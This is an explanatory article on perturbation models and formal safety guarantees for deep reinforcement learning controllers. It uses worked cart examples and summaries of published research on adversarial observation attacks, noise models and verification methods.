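# Perturbation models for deep reinforcement learning policies and the safety guarantees that depend on them

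## Neural-network controllers, their errors and what a guarantee states

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each one. The training algorithm adjusts the network to maximize the total reward. The trained network, or policy, can then serve as a controller that repeatedly receives measurements from a machine and returns commands. Researchers have built such controllers for robots, power systems, traffic signals and satellites.

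Sensors are never exact and motors do not carry out commands exactly, so a controller that works well in its simulator can fail on the real machine. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the controller reaches its goal, stays out of danger or earns a certain reward despite such errors, but it covers only the errors that the proof assumes. The perturbation model is the set of assumptions about where errors enter, how large they can be, and whether they are random or chosen by an adversary.

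### The control loop

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes a neural-network policy that controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, in orbit. Once a second, the onboard software gives the network 39 numbers, including the angle between the satellite's current and target orientations, its turning rate, the local magnetic field and the speeds of three reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn the satellite one way by accelerating the other way. The network converts these numbers into a torque command for each wheel. Training took place entirely in simulation, where each step produced a reward that was high when the satellite pointed within about one degree of its target and low when it turned away or spun too fast.

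In general terms, the system has a true state s at each time step. The policy π receives an observation and returns an action a. The dynamics f give the next true state from the present one and the action, and the reward function attaches a number to the step. If the observation is exact, the next state is s' = f(s, π(s)). If the observation contains an error δ, it becomes

s' = f(s, π(s + δ)).

The error affects only one of the two occurrences of s, the one that the policy receives as input. The system moves from its true state, while the policy picks an action for the state that the sensors indicate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. An error in the coordinates does not move the car, but it can lead the policy to steer into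 a wall.

A toy example makes the arithmetic visible. A cart stands on a straight track, s metres from a mark. The policy commands a move back by half the observed distance, π(o) = −0.5·o, and the cart moves exactly as commanded, so f(s, a) = s + a. From s = 1 an exact sensor brings the cart to 0.5. If the sensor reads 0.2 m too much, the observation is 1.2, the action is −0.6 and the cart ends at 0.4. (A calculation that wrongly started the move from the observed position would give 0.6.)

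### Terms

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function and usually a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The cart is a simple case in which the next state is certain. If the command set the cart's acceleration instead of its displacement, the state would have to include speed as well as position. Djebko and colleagues similarly give their network two consecutive sets of measurements, so that the input shows how the satellite is changing.

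Suppose the cart's goal set is all positions within 0.1 m of the mark, and the cart receives a reward of −1 for every step until it enters that set. With an exact sensor, its distance from the mark is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625 m. Its termination time T, the number of steps until it enters the goal set, is 4, and its undiscounted cumulative reward is −4. A discounted sum multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum for the same episode is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44.

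The difference matters when the system may never reach its goal. If the sensor reads 0.2 m too little at every step, the cart goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and approaches 0.2, where the observation would be zero and the policy would command no movement. The cart never reaches the goal, so T is infinite. The undiscounted reward falls without limit, while the discounted one levels off at −10. For this reason, *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which bounds undiscounted rewards, requires a finitely terminating system, meaning one whose expected termination time is finite from every initial state.

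Errors are usually limited to a norm ball, the set of all δ whose length in a chosen norm is at most ε. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single number in the observation, the 2-norm is the straight-line distance, and the 1-norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With ε = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in both the position and the speed of a cart is in the ∞-norm ball but outside the 2-norm ball, because its 2-norm is about 0.14.

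A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so it limits how much harm an error of a given size can do. The cart's policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so an observation error of 0.2 changes the command by 0.1 at most. Many proofs assume such a constant for the policy, the dynamics or both, because a computer can check only finitely many states and the constant makes it possible to extend the result to the states in between.

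Describing random errors requires two more terms, support and independence. The support of a random δ is the set of values it can take. It is bounded for an error spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, but not for a normally distributed error, which can be of any size. Draws are independent if knowing the error at one step does not help predict the error at the next. For the InnoCube simulator, Djebko and colleagues measured their sensors in a thermal vacuum chamber and split the error into white noise, which the simulator drew afresh at every step, and a bias, which it drew once per manoeuvre and then kept. On one axis of the gyroscope, the bias had about nine times the standard deviation of the white noise. The total error was therefore far from independent between steps, and a persistent error can keep a system from reaching its target, as in the cart example.

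### What the claims state

Proofs about controllers concern three kinds of property. A controller may have to reach a goal set, as when the satellite must come within one degree of its target on every axis. It may have to avoid an unsafe set, such as turning rates above 20 degrees per second on InnoCube, at which the onboard safety software switched the policy off. Or it may have to earn at least a given reward, which measures how well it performs, not only whether it succeeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, a survey by Landers and Doryab (2023), uses the computer science terms for the first two properties, "liveness" (something good eventually happens) and "safety" (nothing bad ever happens).

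A guarantee can also combine these properties. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) consider systems that must reach a target set without first entering an unsafe one, such as a self-driving car that has to arrive without leaving its lanes. For reward, Zhi and colleagues bound both the expected cumulative reward and the probability that a single episode's reward falls far below that expectation. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) compute a lower bound on a risk-averse measure of reward, which penalizes variation between episodes, assuming a limit on the total error over an episode.

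Each of these claims is that a property holds under a given model of the system and a given perturbation model, so the guarantee depends on both. On InnoCube, the reaction wheels sometimes failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after the software switched them on, and the simulator did not include this behaviour. The policy coped with the delay, but a proof based on the simulator's wheel dynamics would not have covered it, however careful its treatment of sensor noise.

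The perturbation model also determines whether a guarantee holds for every allowed δ or, when δ is random, with probability at least p. This probability describes the randomness of the errors, not doubt about the proof. When p = 0.99, the proof shows with certainty that at most one run in a hundred fails on average, provided the noise follows the assumed distribution.

A claim about every allowed sequence of errors can be false while a claim about random errors of the same maximum size is true. Suppose the cart starts at 1 m and each step has an error of up to 0.2 m. It is false that the cart reaches its goal for every allowed sequence, because a constant error of −0.2 m keeps it away forever. Now suppose each error is drawn independently and uniformly from between −0.2 and 0.2 m. After three steps the cart is either already in the goal set or at most 0.3 m from the mark, and each step from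 there has at least a one in four chance of ending in the goal set. The cart therefore arrives with probability 1, in at most seven steps on average. A constant error of −0.2 m is still possible in principle, but it has probability zero.

The right claim depends on the source of the errors. A claim about every δ requires knowing only how large the errors can be, not how they arise, and it holds even against an adversary that picks the worst error at each step. However, it may fail because of sequences that no real sensor would produce. A probabilistic claim can hold despite such sequences, but it requires assuming a distribution, and often independence. If the noise is normally distributed, a probabilistic claim is often the only realistic option, because the noise is unbounded and few controllers can withstand arbitrarily large errors.

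Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use both forms in turn. Their tool first tries to prove that the system stays out of the unsafe set for every δ in the support of the noise. If that fails, it uses supermartingales (quantities whose expected next value is never above the present one) to look for lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe for unlimited time. If the lower bound is too close to zero to be useful, it does the same for a fixed number of steps.

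### Tests and proofs

Interest in such proofs grew after 2017, when researchers showed that small changes to a trained policy's input can greatly reduce its performance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play four Atari games using three learning algorithms, then altered the screen images before the policy received them. For each image, they computed how changing each pixel would affect the policy's preference for its chosen action, and shifted every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that weakened that preference. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases.

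This is less than the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, so the altered image looks identical to the original once stored in that format. An attacker would therefore have to alter the image after that point in the processing. Larger changes do not have this limitation. In the game Pong, Huang and colleagues found that the most harmful way to alter only a few pixels was to draw a false ball below the real one. Attacks also worked, though less well, when the attacker had no access to the policy and computed the changes on another policy for the same game. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently reported the same year that very small changes easily fool such policies.

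Random errors can be almost harmless even when worst-case errors of similar visibility are not. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested surgical robot policies on artificial tissue. Imperceptible random noise in the camera image hardly affected the policies' success rate at removing fragments from a wound, but changes optimized at every step under a size limit reduced that rate to zero. These policies learned from human demonstrations rather than rewards, but the same difference between random and worst-case errors separates the two forms of guarantee.

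Developers responded by training policies on perturbed observations or by penalizing abrupt changes in their output. Li and colleagues point out that attackers then adapted new attacks to these defences. A policy that withstands every known attack may therefore still fail against a new one. For example, the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes controllers for four-legged robots that withstood attacks through a single channel but failed when the attacker combined false commands, false observations and physical disturbances.

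Successful trials in the field have the same limitation. In orbit, the InnoCube policy reached its one-degree target in all seven repeated manoeuvres. The satellite's standard controller, which engineers had tuned by hand for a less demanding mission, did so three times. This is good evidence that the policy works under ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about rare failures. If the manoeuvres were independent trials, a controller that failed one time in three would still pass all seven about 6% of the time. Djebko and colleagues call for research on formal verification. The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL (2026), steered a small satellite with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and used the flight to test monitoring systems designed to intervene near safety limits or hand over to a backup. The monitoring systems ran in "shadow mode", without taking control.

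Testing can show that a policy fails but not that it never fails, because even a single sensor reading has infinitely many possible errors. The cart passes tests with an exact sensor and with a constant error of +0.2 m, and it would pass a thousand runs with independent random errors, but it fails with a constant error of −0.2 m. Verification, as Landers and Doryab define it, either establishes a property for an infinite set of inputs or produces a counterexample.

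A short calculation can cover every possible sequence of errors up to a given size ε. After each step, the cart's distance is at most half the sum of its previous distance and ε. If the cart starts at 1 m, its distance after n steps is therefore at most ε + (1 − ε)/2^n. With ε = 0.05, this bound falls below 0.1 after five steps, so the cart always reaches its goal within five steps. A neural network cannot be reduced to one line of algebra, and because the controller runs it at every time step, any looseness in a bound on its output can accumulate.

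## The choices that make up a perturbation model

A perturbation model must specify the size of the errors, where they enter, and whether they come from a set or a probability distribution. It must also specify whether the limit on the errors applies to each step or to the whole episode, how errors at different steps depend on each other, and what an adversary can see and remember.

### Where the error enters

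An additive error δ can enter the control loop at three points:

- the observation, so that s' = f(s, π(s + δ))
- the action, so that s' = f(s, π(s) + δ)
- the dynamics, so that s' = f(s, π(s)) + δ

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite of more than sixty simulated tasks, has a separate module for each point. Its dynamics module can also change the system itself, for example by lengthening a robot's torso or adding wind. The suite can also corrupt the observed reward, but that only matters while the policy is still learning.

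Besides adding noise to a signal, a perturbation model can delay the signal, make the error grow with the signal's size, or replace the signal. The simulator in *DeXtreme* (2022), which models a robot hand turning a cube, delays observations and commands by random amounts. The noise model in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), also for a robot hand, includes a component that grows with the size of the command. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests some policies by replacing the chosen action with a random one at up to 20% of steps.

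The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop more finely and also separates errors that move the system before, during and after a transition. But it groups all of these with action errors as changes to the dynamics, because the policy still receives correct observations while its commands have a different effect. An observation error does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas an error in the dynamics moves the system whatever the policy does, and so affects the rest of the episode.

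A Lipschitz constant can convert a bound on one kind of error into a bound on another. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) trains a network to imitate a slower controller that plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. It treats the difference between the two controllers as an action error of at most ε. If the next state changes by at most L (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of change in the action, this error moves the next state by at most L·ε, so existing methods for disturbances in the dynamics apply.

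The policy's Lipschitz constant converts a limit on observation error into a limit on action error in the same way. The conversion is exact for the cart because its policy is linear. A neural network's constant reflects the point where its output changes fastest, so the converted limit usually allows action errors that no observation error within the original limit could cause. The reverse conversion fails when a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, pushes the system in a direction in which its policy never steers.

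### Sets and distributions

A worst-case model allows any error that keeps the observation within a given set. Zhang and colleagues write this set as B(s), the observations that an adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. The set is often a norm ball around s, and its size can vary with the state, which suits a distance sensor that becomes less accurate at long range.

In a random model, δ has a probability distribution μ. Zhi and colleagues use the same μ at every step and require that it either have bounded support or perturb each number in the observation independently. A normal distribution has unbounded support, so it must meet the second condition. For example, the error in the cart's position must not help predict the error in its speed. Gu and colleagues offer normal and uniform noise as defaults.

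The two approaches can be combined by letting an adversary choose the distribution. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) study this for the dynamics in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where the adversary picks the probabilities of the next states from an allowed set and the next state is then drawn at random. They warn that too small a set misses changes the controller will meet in use, while too large a set leads to overcautious behaviour. Schott and colleagues note that training against a very large set produces a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.

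### Budgets

A per-step budget limits every error to ε but puts no limit on their sum, so an adversary can keep going forever. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the whole episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

With a total budget of B = 1, an adversary can make one error of size 1, a hundred errors of size 0.1 or a thousand of about 0.03. It can therefore concentrate its errors on the moments that matter, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in Pong. A guarantee for a total budget B also covers every per-step attack of size ε on an episode of at most (B/ε)² steps. For B = 1 and ε = 0.2 that is only 25 steps, so such guarantees offer little protection against small errors that persist through a long episode.

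A budget can also limit the number of steps attacked. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) allows attacks on at most Γ steps per episode. Its adversary attacks when the policy strongly prefers one action over another, which suggests that the choice matters. In one Pong episode, a small change to the image just before the ball arrived made the policy move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball, while a change when the ball was far away had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games, this adversary reduced the reward as much as one that attacked at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

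### Dependence over time

Random errors can be independent at each step, constant for a whole episode, or something in between. Both robot-hand projects trained their policies with a mixture of noise redrawn at every step and noise drawn once per episode.

*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) compares noise redrawn at every step with noise drawn once per episode, using 1,000 simulated episodes for each kind. The policy pushes a box to a target position and angle. It succeeded in 99.1% of episodes without noise and in 99.0% with normally distributed noise redrawn at every step (standard deviations of 0.45 cm and 0.09 radians). When noise of the same spread was drawn once per episode, success fell to 84.5% and the average time to reach the target rose from 5.4 to 9.1 seconds.

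They attribute this to constant noise shifting every observation in the same direction, whereas independent errors average out to zero. The box had to stop within 0.75 cm of its target, and a constant shift of this spread exceeds 0.75 cm in about a quarter of episodes. Surprisingly, adding some step-by-step noise to the constant noise raised the success rate again, to 91.3%. The cart example below suggests a possible reason.

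A perturbation model can also limit how the error changes over time. Liang and colleagues point out that most work on robust policies lets the error jump freely within its norm ball, as if a strong wind could reverse direction from one step to the next. They limit the change between steps to at most ε̄, usually with ε̄ = ε/5. The limit has no effect if ε̄ is 2ε or more. *TCRL* (2026) uses a limit that adapts at each step instead of a fixed ε̄.

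This condition can only reduce the adversary's options, so it cannot make the worst case worse. But when Liang and colleagues attacked a policy from an earlier robust training method, the attacks did more harm under a fairly tight limit than under a loose one. Their adversaries were trained networks, which search imperfectly, and they probably found the damaging, steady attacks more easily in a smaller space. A policy's worst-case reward can therefore be lower than its measured reward under a trained adversary.

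When a sensor is modelled by the probability of each reading, a related choice is how the true probabilities can deviate from the modelled ones. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes "sticky" deviations, which are the same whenever the system is in the same situation, from "non-sticky" ones, which can also depend on the history. Non-sticky deviations include all the sticky ones, so a policy can never tolerate larger deviations in the non-sticky case than in the sticky case.

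### What the adversary knows

The weakest adversary chooses all its errors before the episode starts. Stronger ones react to the true state, to the policy's past actions or to random events. Worst-case analyses usually also assume that the adversary knows the policy. The standard term for an attacker who can inspect the network is "white-box", and Schott and colleagues note that white-box attacks are the most dangerous.

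Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary sees the true state but has no memory, and that it always responds to the same state with the same error. If the policy also has no memory and the budget applies per step, this assumption does not weaken the adversary, because the past does not affect what it can still achieve. Memory does matter when the budget covers the whole episode, because the adversary has to keep track of how much is left. Kumar and colleagues therefore let each error depend on everything that has happened so far.

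Memory can also help the policy. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) observes that most earlier work on false observations considered only memoryless players, although a policy that remembers past observations may detect a pattern in the false ones and earn more reward. The designer has to decide which of these abilities are realistic. For changes in the dynamics, Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary without memory if the real system works like the simulator but with different probabilities, and one with memory if hidden variables influence the real system.

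### One cart under different models

The cart from the first section shows how much these choices matter. It starts at s = 1, and its goal is |s| ≤ 0.1. The observation contains an error δ, so

s' = s − 0.5(s + δ) = 0.5s − 0.5δ.

| Observation error | Does the cart reach its goal? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, in 4 steps |
| Adversary, up to 0.2 at every step | Not necessarily; the adversary can prevent it |
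| Independent uniform draws from [−0.2, 0.2] | With probability 1, in at most 7 steps on average |
| One uniform draw from [−0.2, 0.2], kept for the episode | With probability 3/4 |
| Adversary, up to 0.2 at no more than Γ steps | Yes, in at most 4 + Γ steps |
| Adversary, total Euclidean budget of 1 | Yes, but it can take about 100 steps |

With a constant error δ, the position after n steps is

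sₙ = −δ + (1 + δ)/2ⁿ,

which approaches −δ. An adversary can therefore keep the cart out of its goal set forever with any constant error of −0.1 or below, not only with the −0.2 of the first section, while an adversary limited to less than 0.1 cannot prevent arrival.

With the same adversary, each step gives |s'| ≤ 0.5|s| + 0.1, so a cart within 1 m of the mark is within 0.6 m after the next step. Under this perturbation model, the controller therefore satisfies a guarantee of staying within 1 m of the mark, even though it fails a guarantee of reaching its goal.

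If the errors are independent and uniform, the cart is within 0.3 m of the mark after three steps, as before. From a distance d between 0.1 and 0.3 m, the next position is uniformly distributed over an interval 0.2 m wide, and the part of this interval inside the goal set has probability 1 − 2.5d. This is at least 1/4, so the probability of still being outside falls by at least a quarter with every further step:

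P(T > 3 + n) ≤ 0.75ⁿ.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the cart arrives with probability 1. The expected time is the sum of P(T > k) over all k ≥ 0, which is at most 3 + (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 3 + 4 = 7. The probability of needing more than 50 steps is below 1.4 in a million. Zhi and colleagues call this kind of exponential decline in P(T > k) the "concentration property" and require it for their bounds on unusually high or low rewards. A supermartingale can certify arrival for controllers too complex for such a calculation by hand.

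Now suppose that the sensor draws its error δ once, from the same uniform distribution, and keeps it. The cart then approaches −δ. If δ is −0.1 or below, which has probability 1/4, the cart never reaches the goal set. It reaches the set for any larger δ, even when δ is above 0.1 and −δ lies beyond the set, because its steps are too short to jump over the set and it stops as soon as it enters. The expected termination time is therefore infinite, and the system is no longer finitely terminating.

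At any single step, this error has the same distribution as the independent one, so a test that recorded only the size of the sensor's errors could not distinguish the two cases. Determining whether a real sensor's errors are bounded or independent requires measuring them over time. If the sensor had both kinds of error at once, the cart would again reach the goal set with probability 1, because the independent part would eventually move it there from its false resting point. Something similar may explain why extra noise helped the box-pushing policy.

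The error is at most 0.2 m in all three cases, yet the cart may never arrive, is certain to arrive, or arrives three times out of four. With the same bound on the error, the outcome depends on whether an adversary may choose δ and, if not, whether the draws are independent.

Limiting how quickly the error can change would not help the cart, because the most harmful error is constant. The adversary also does not need to observe anything, since it can choose δ = −0.2 in advance. Observation matters if the cart starts at either 1 or −1 and the adversary does not know which. From −1, a constant error of −0.2 helps the cart, which reaches the goal set in two steps. No fixed sequence of errors up to 0.2 can keep the cart out of the goal set from both starting points, because two carts with the same errors halve the distance between them at each step and so cannot remain on opposite sides of the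 set. An adversary that sees the cart's position can keep it out from either starting point.

An adversary that may attack only Γ steps does best to wait until the cart reaches 0.125 m and then apply an error of −0.2 at each of the next Γ steps, which keeps the cart between 0.125 and 0.2 m. The next step without an attack takes the cart into the goal set, so each attack delays the cart by exactly one step.

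With a total Euclidean budget of 1, the adversary can also let the cart approach without perturbing it and then hold it just outside the goal set. Holding it there takes an error of about −0.1 per step, which uses 0.1² = 0.01 of the squared budget, so the adversary can do this for about a hundred steps, and the cart arrives at step 104. No plan can prevent arrival. If the cart has not arrived after N steps, its distances after those steps add up to more than 0.1N. Summing |s'| ≤ 0.5(|s| + |δ|) over the N steps shows that they also add up to less than 0.9 plus the sum of the |δ|, and the budget limits that sum to √N. But 0.1N < 0.9 + √N is false from N = 118 onwards, so the cart always arrives within 118 steps. Under this budget, a claim that the cart eventually arrives is therefore true, but a claim that it arrives within 50 steps is false.

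### A cart that must never leave

Suppose instead that the cart never stops and must always stay within 1 m of the mark. This is easy to guarantee against an adversary, even with errors of up to 1 m, because |s'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Under independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the cart eventually leaves the limits with probability 1. This is because, from any position within the limits, the chance of leaving at the next step is at least 1.5 × 10⁻²³, the probability of an error beyond ten standard deviations. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason why unbounded noise eventually drives systems out of any bounded set.

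In practice, the cart is very safe. Its position settles into a normal distribution whose variance v satisfies v = 0.25v + 0.25 × 0.2², so the standard deviation is about 0.115 m. The 1 m limit is 8.7 standard deviations away, and the long-run chance of being outside it at any given step is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. At one step per second, the cart would typically stay within the limit for billions of years. The risk is greatest on the first step, which has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of taking the cart past the limit when it starts at s = 1.

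A guarantee for unlimited time is therefore impossible here, although the risk over any realistic period is negligible. For this reason, Cosner and colleagues, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) all bound the probability of exit within a fixed number of steps. Another option is to assume that the noise never exceeds 1 m, which is five standard deviations. This assumption alters fewer than one reading in a million, but it changes the result from certain exit to no exit. The guarantee then holds only if the sensor never produces a larger error.

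Independent errors make the cart more likely to reach the goal, since one favourable run of errors is enough, but they also make it more likely to break the limit, since any step can bring an extreme error. If the normally distributed error is instead drawn once and then kept, the cart breaks the limit only if that draw exceeds 1 m in size, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

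## Worst-case errors in what the policy observes

For the cart, a short calculation was enough to find the most harmful observation errors. Zhang and colleagues treat the general problem with the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds the set B(s) of allowed observations to an ordinary Markov decision process.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

At each step, the memoryless adversary shows the policy an observation ν(s) from B(s). The policy may be random, so π(a|ν(s)) is the probability that it picks action a. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of imperfect sensors, each state instead produces each observation with a fixed probability.

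Let Ṽ(s) be the expected discounted reward of a fixed policy that starts in s and faces the worst adversary. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The bracket contains the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this total over the policy's actions and the possible next states. The minimum selects the observation ŝ that makes this average lowest, and this false state appears only inside π.

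To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for Ṽ, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 690 rounds reduce it a thousandfold.

When the policy is fixed, it is part of the environment for the adversary. The adversary therefore has an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are the observations it shows and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. It follows that a worst adversary exists, that it does not need to act randomly, and that it is worst from every starting state. But finding this adversary requires going through every state and every observation in B(s), which is possible for a small grid but not for a robot with a dozen continuous measurements.

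### A policy that earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from S₁ to S₂, then to S₃, then back to S₁. The policy earns 1 for moving out of S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the policy any of the three states at any time.

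Without an adversary, the best policy moves out of S₁ and then stays in S₂, earning 100 from any starting state. The adversary can defeat it by showing S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. The policy then chooses the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. A policy that flips a coin at every step earns 50, and the adversary cannot reduce this because the policy ignores its observations.

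| Policy | Worst-case value from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

Zhang and colleagues use the example to prove two negative results. The first is that, against an adversary, sometimes no deterministic policy does as well as a random one from every state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any given random one. Six of the eight deterministic policies in the example stay for some observations and move for others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action, and they earn nothing. The other two, "always stay" and "always move", each earn less than the coin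 flip from at least one state.

Second, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. A policy that is best from S₂ and S₃ must earn 100 there. Because the adversary can show it any state, it must stay with probability 1 whatever it observes. But then it also stays in S₁ and earns nothing there. In the last two rows of the table, raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.99 increases what the policy earns from S₂ and S₃ but reduces what it earns from S₁. Without an adversary, this conflict doesn't arise because a policy can choose its action separately in each state.

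This result depends on requiring one policy to achieve the best value from every starting state at once. If the designer fixes the starting state, a finite problem has a best memoryless policy, since the worst-case value changes continuously with the policy's probabilities. The example is also extreme because the adversary can hide the state completely. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for another definition of "optimal" or for policies with memory.

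### How much reward an adversary can remove

An adversary that can barely change the policy's action should not be able to do much harm. Zhang and colleagues make this precise using the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 to 1. If D is the largest such distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), then

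V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|,

where V(s) is the policy's value without an adversary.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. The policy can never lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. If the policy adds normally distributed noise to its command, D is that small only when the adversary can shift the average command by less than about 1.3% of the noise's standard deviation. If the policy is deterministic, D is 0 when the adversary cannot change the command and 1 when it can, so the bound is useless whenever the adversary has any effect.

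A more direct argument gives a tighter bound. Imagine two copies of the system, one with the adversary and one without, that share their random draws as far as possible. At each step they take different actions with probability at most D. They earn the same until that happens, and from then on the difference is worth at most 100. Adding up the discounted probabilities gives a maximum loss of

100·D/(1 − γ + γD),

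which is about 33 for D = 0.005, 50 for D = 0.01 and 92 for D = 0.1. A system in which one wrong action ends all further reward can lose exactly this much, so no bound that depends only on D and γ can be lower. A 1% change in the policy's behaviour really can cost half its reward, because the policy acts so many times.

### Training for smaller changes

Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to motivate a training method that adds a penalty, or regularizer, to the usual objective. The penalty measures how much the policy's output changes under the worst observation in B(s). For a policy with noisy continuous commands, this is the squared shift in the average command, relative to the variance of the noise. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, the penalty applies when a false observation brings another action's score close to or above the preferred action's.

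Computing the penalty requires finding the worst observation, and two methods were tried. A gradient search with added noise finds a harmful observation but can miss the worst one. Convex relaxation replaces the network with simpler functions that bound its output from above and below. It overestimates the largest change in the output, but it can also prove that an action stays within limits. With either method, training does not enforce the theorem's bound, because the penalty covers only the states that the policy visits in training and adds up the changes instead of limiting the largest one.

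They compared this with adversarial training, which attacks the observations while the policy learns. The table gives their 2020 results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with errors of up to 0.075 in each normalized measurement. They trained all the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and averaged the results over 50 episodes.

| Training | Reward without attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
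|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 |
| PPO with attacks in half the training steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Regularized, gradient search | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Regularized, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |

Adversarial training made the policy perform very badly even without an attack, whereas the regularizer improved its reward under attack without lowering its normal reward. The gain was larger for Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 measurements, where the regularizer with gradient search raised the reward under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074. One attack in these tests looked for the observation that changed the action most. Another learned to predict the reward that would follow each action, then searched for the observation that led to the action with the lowest predicted reward. The second attack was much more effective than the first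 on ordinary Hopper policies.

The attacks may miss the worst errors, so these figures are only upper bounds on the worst-case reward, and a guarantee would need a lower bound. For the last policy in the table, the worst-case reward is at most about 1,224, apart from sampling error, and could be far lower. The ranking of the two regularized policies is also uncertain, because the attacks may have come closer to the worst case for one than for the other.

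### Learned adversaries

Stronger attacks soon lowered these limits. The adversary's problem is a Markov decision process, so reinforcement learning can train the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a second neural network as the adversary. This network receives the true state and outputs an error, which the program clips to the budget. Its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The attack requires running the policy but not inspecting it.

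The learned adversary reduced the reward of ordinary PPO on Hopper to 636 and that of the regularized version to 1,076, with policies whose normal rewards were practically the same as in 2020. The difference was larger for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that normally earned 5,687. The strongest earlier attack stopped the robot, which then earned 268, but the learned adversary made it walk in the wrong direction and earn −872.

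A policy can be vulnerable because its network reacts abruptly to small changes in its input, or because its decisions are fragile even without a network, as in the three-state example. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper gives another example of fragile decisions on a grid with a target and several traps, where a lookup table stores the exact best action for each cell. An adversary that shifts the observed position by one cell can repeatedly send this policy into a trap. Penalizing abrupt changes mainly addresses the network's sensitivity. On Hopper, the strongest penalty they tried cut the normal reward to 1,436, and no penalty strength matched their best alternative.

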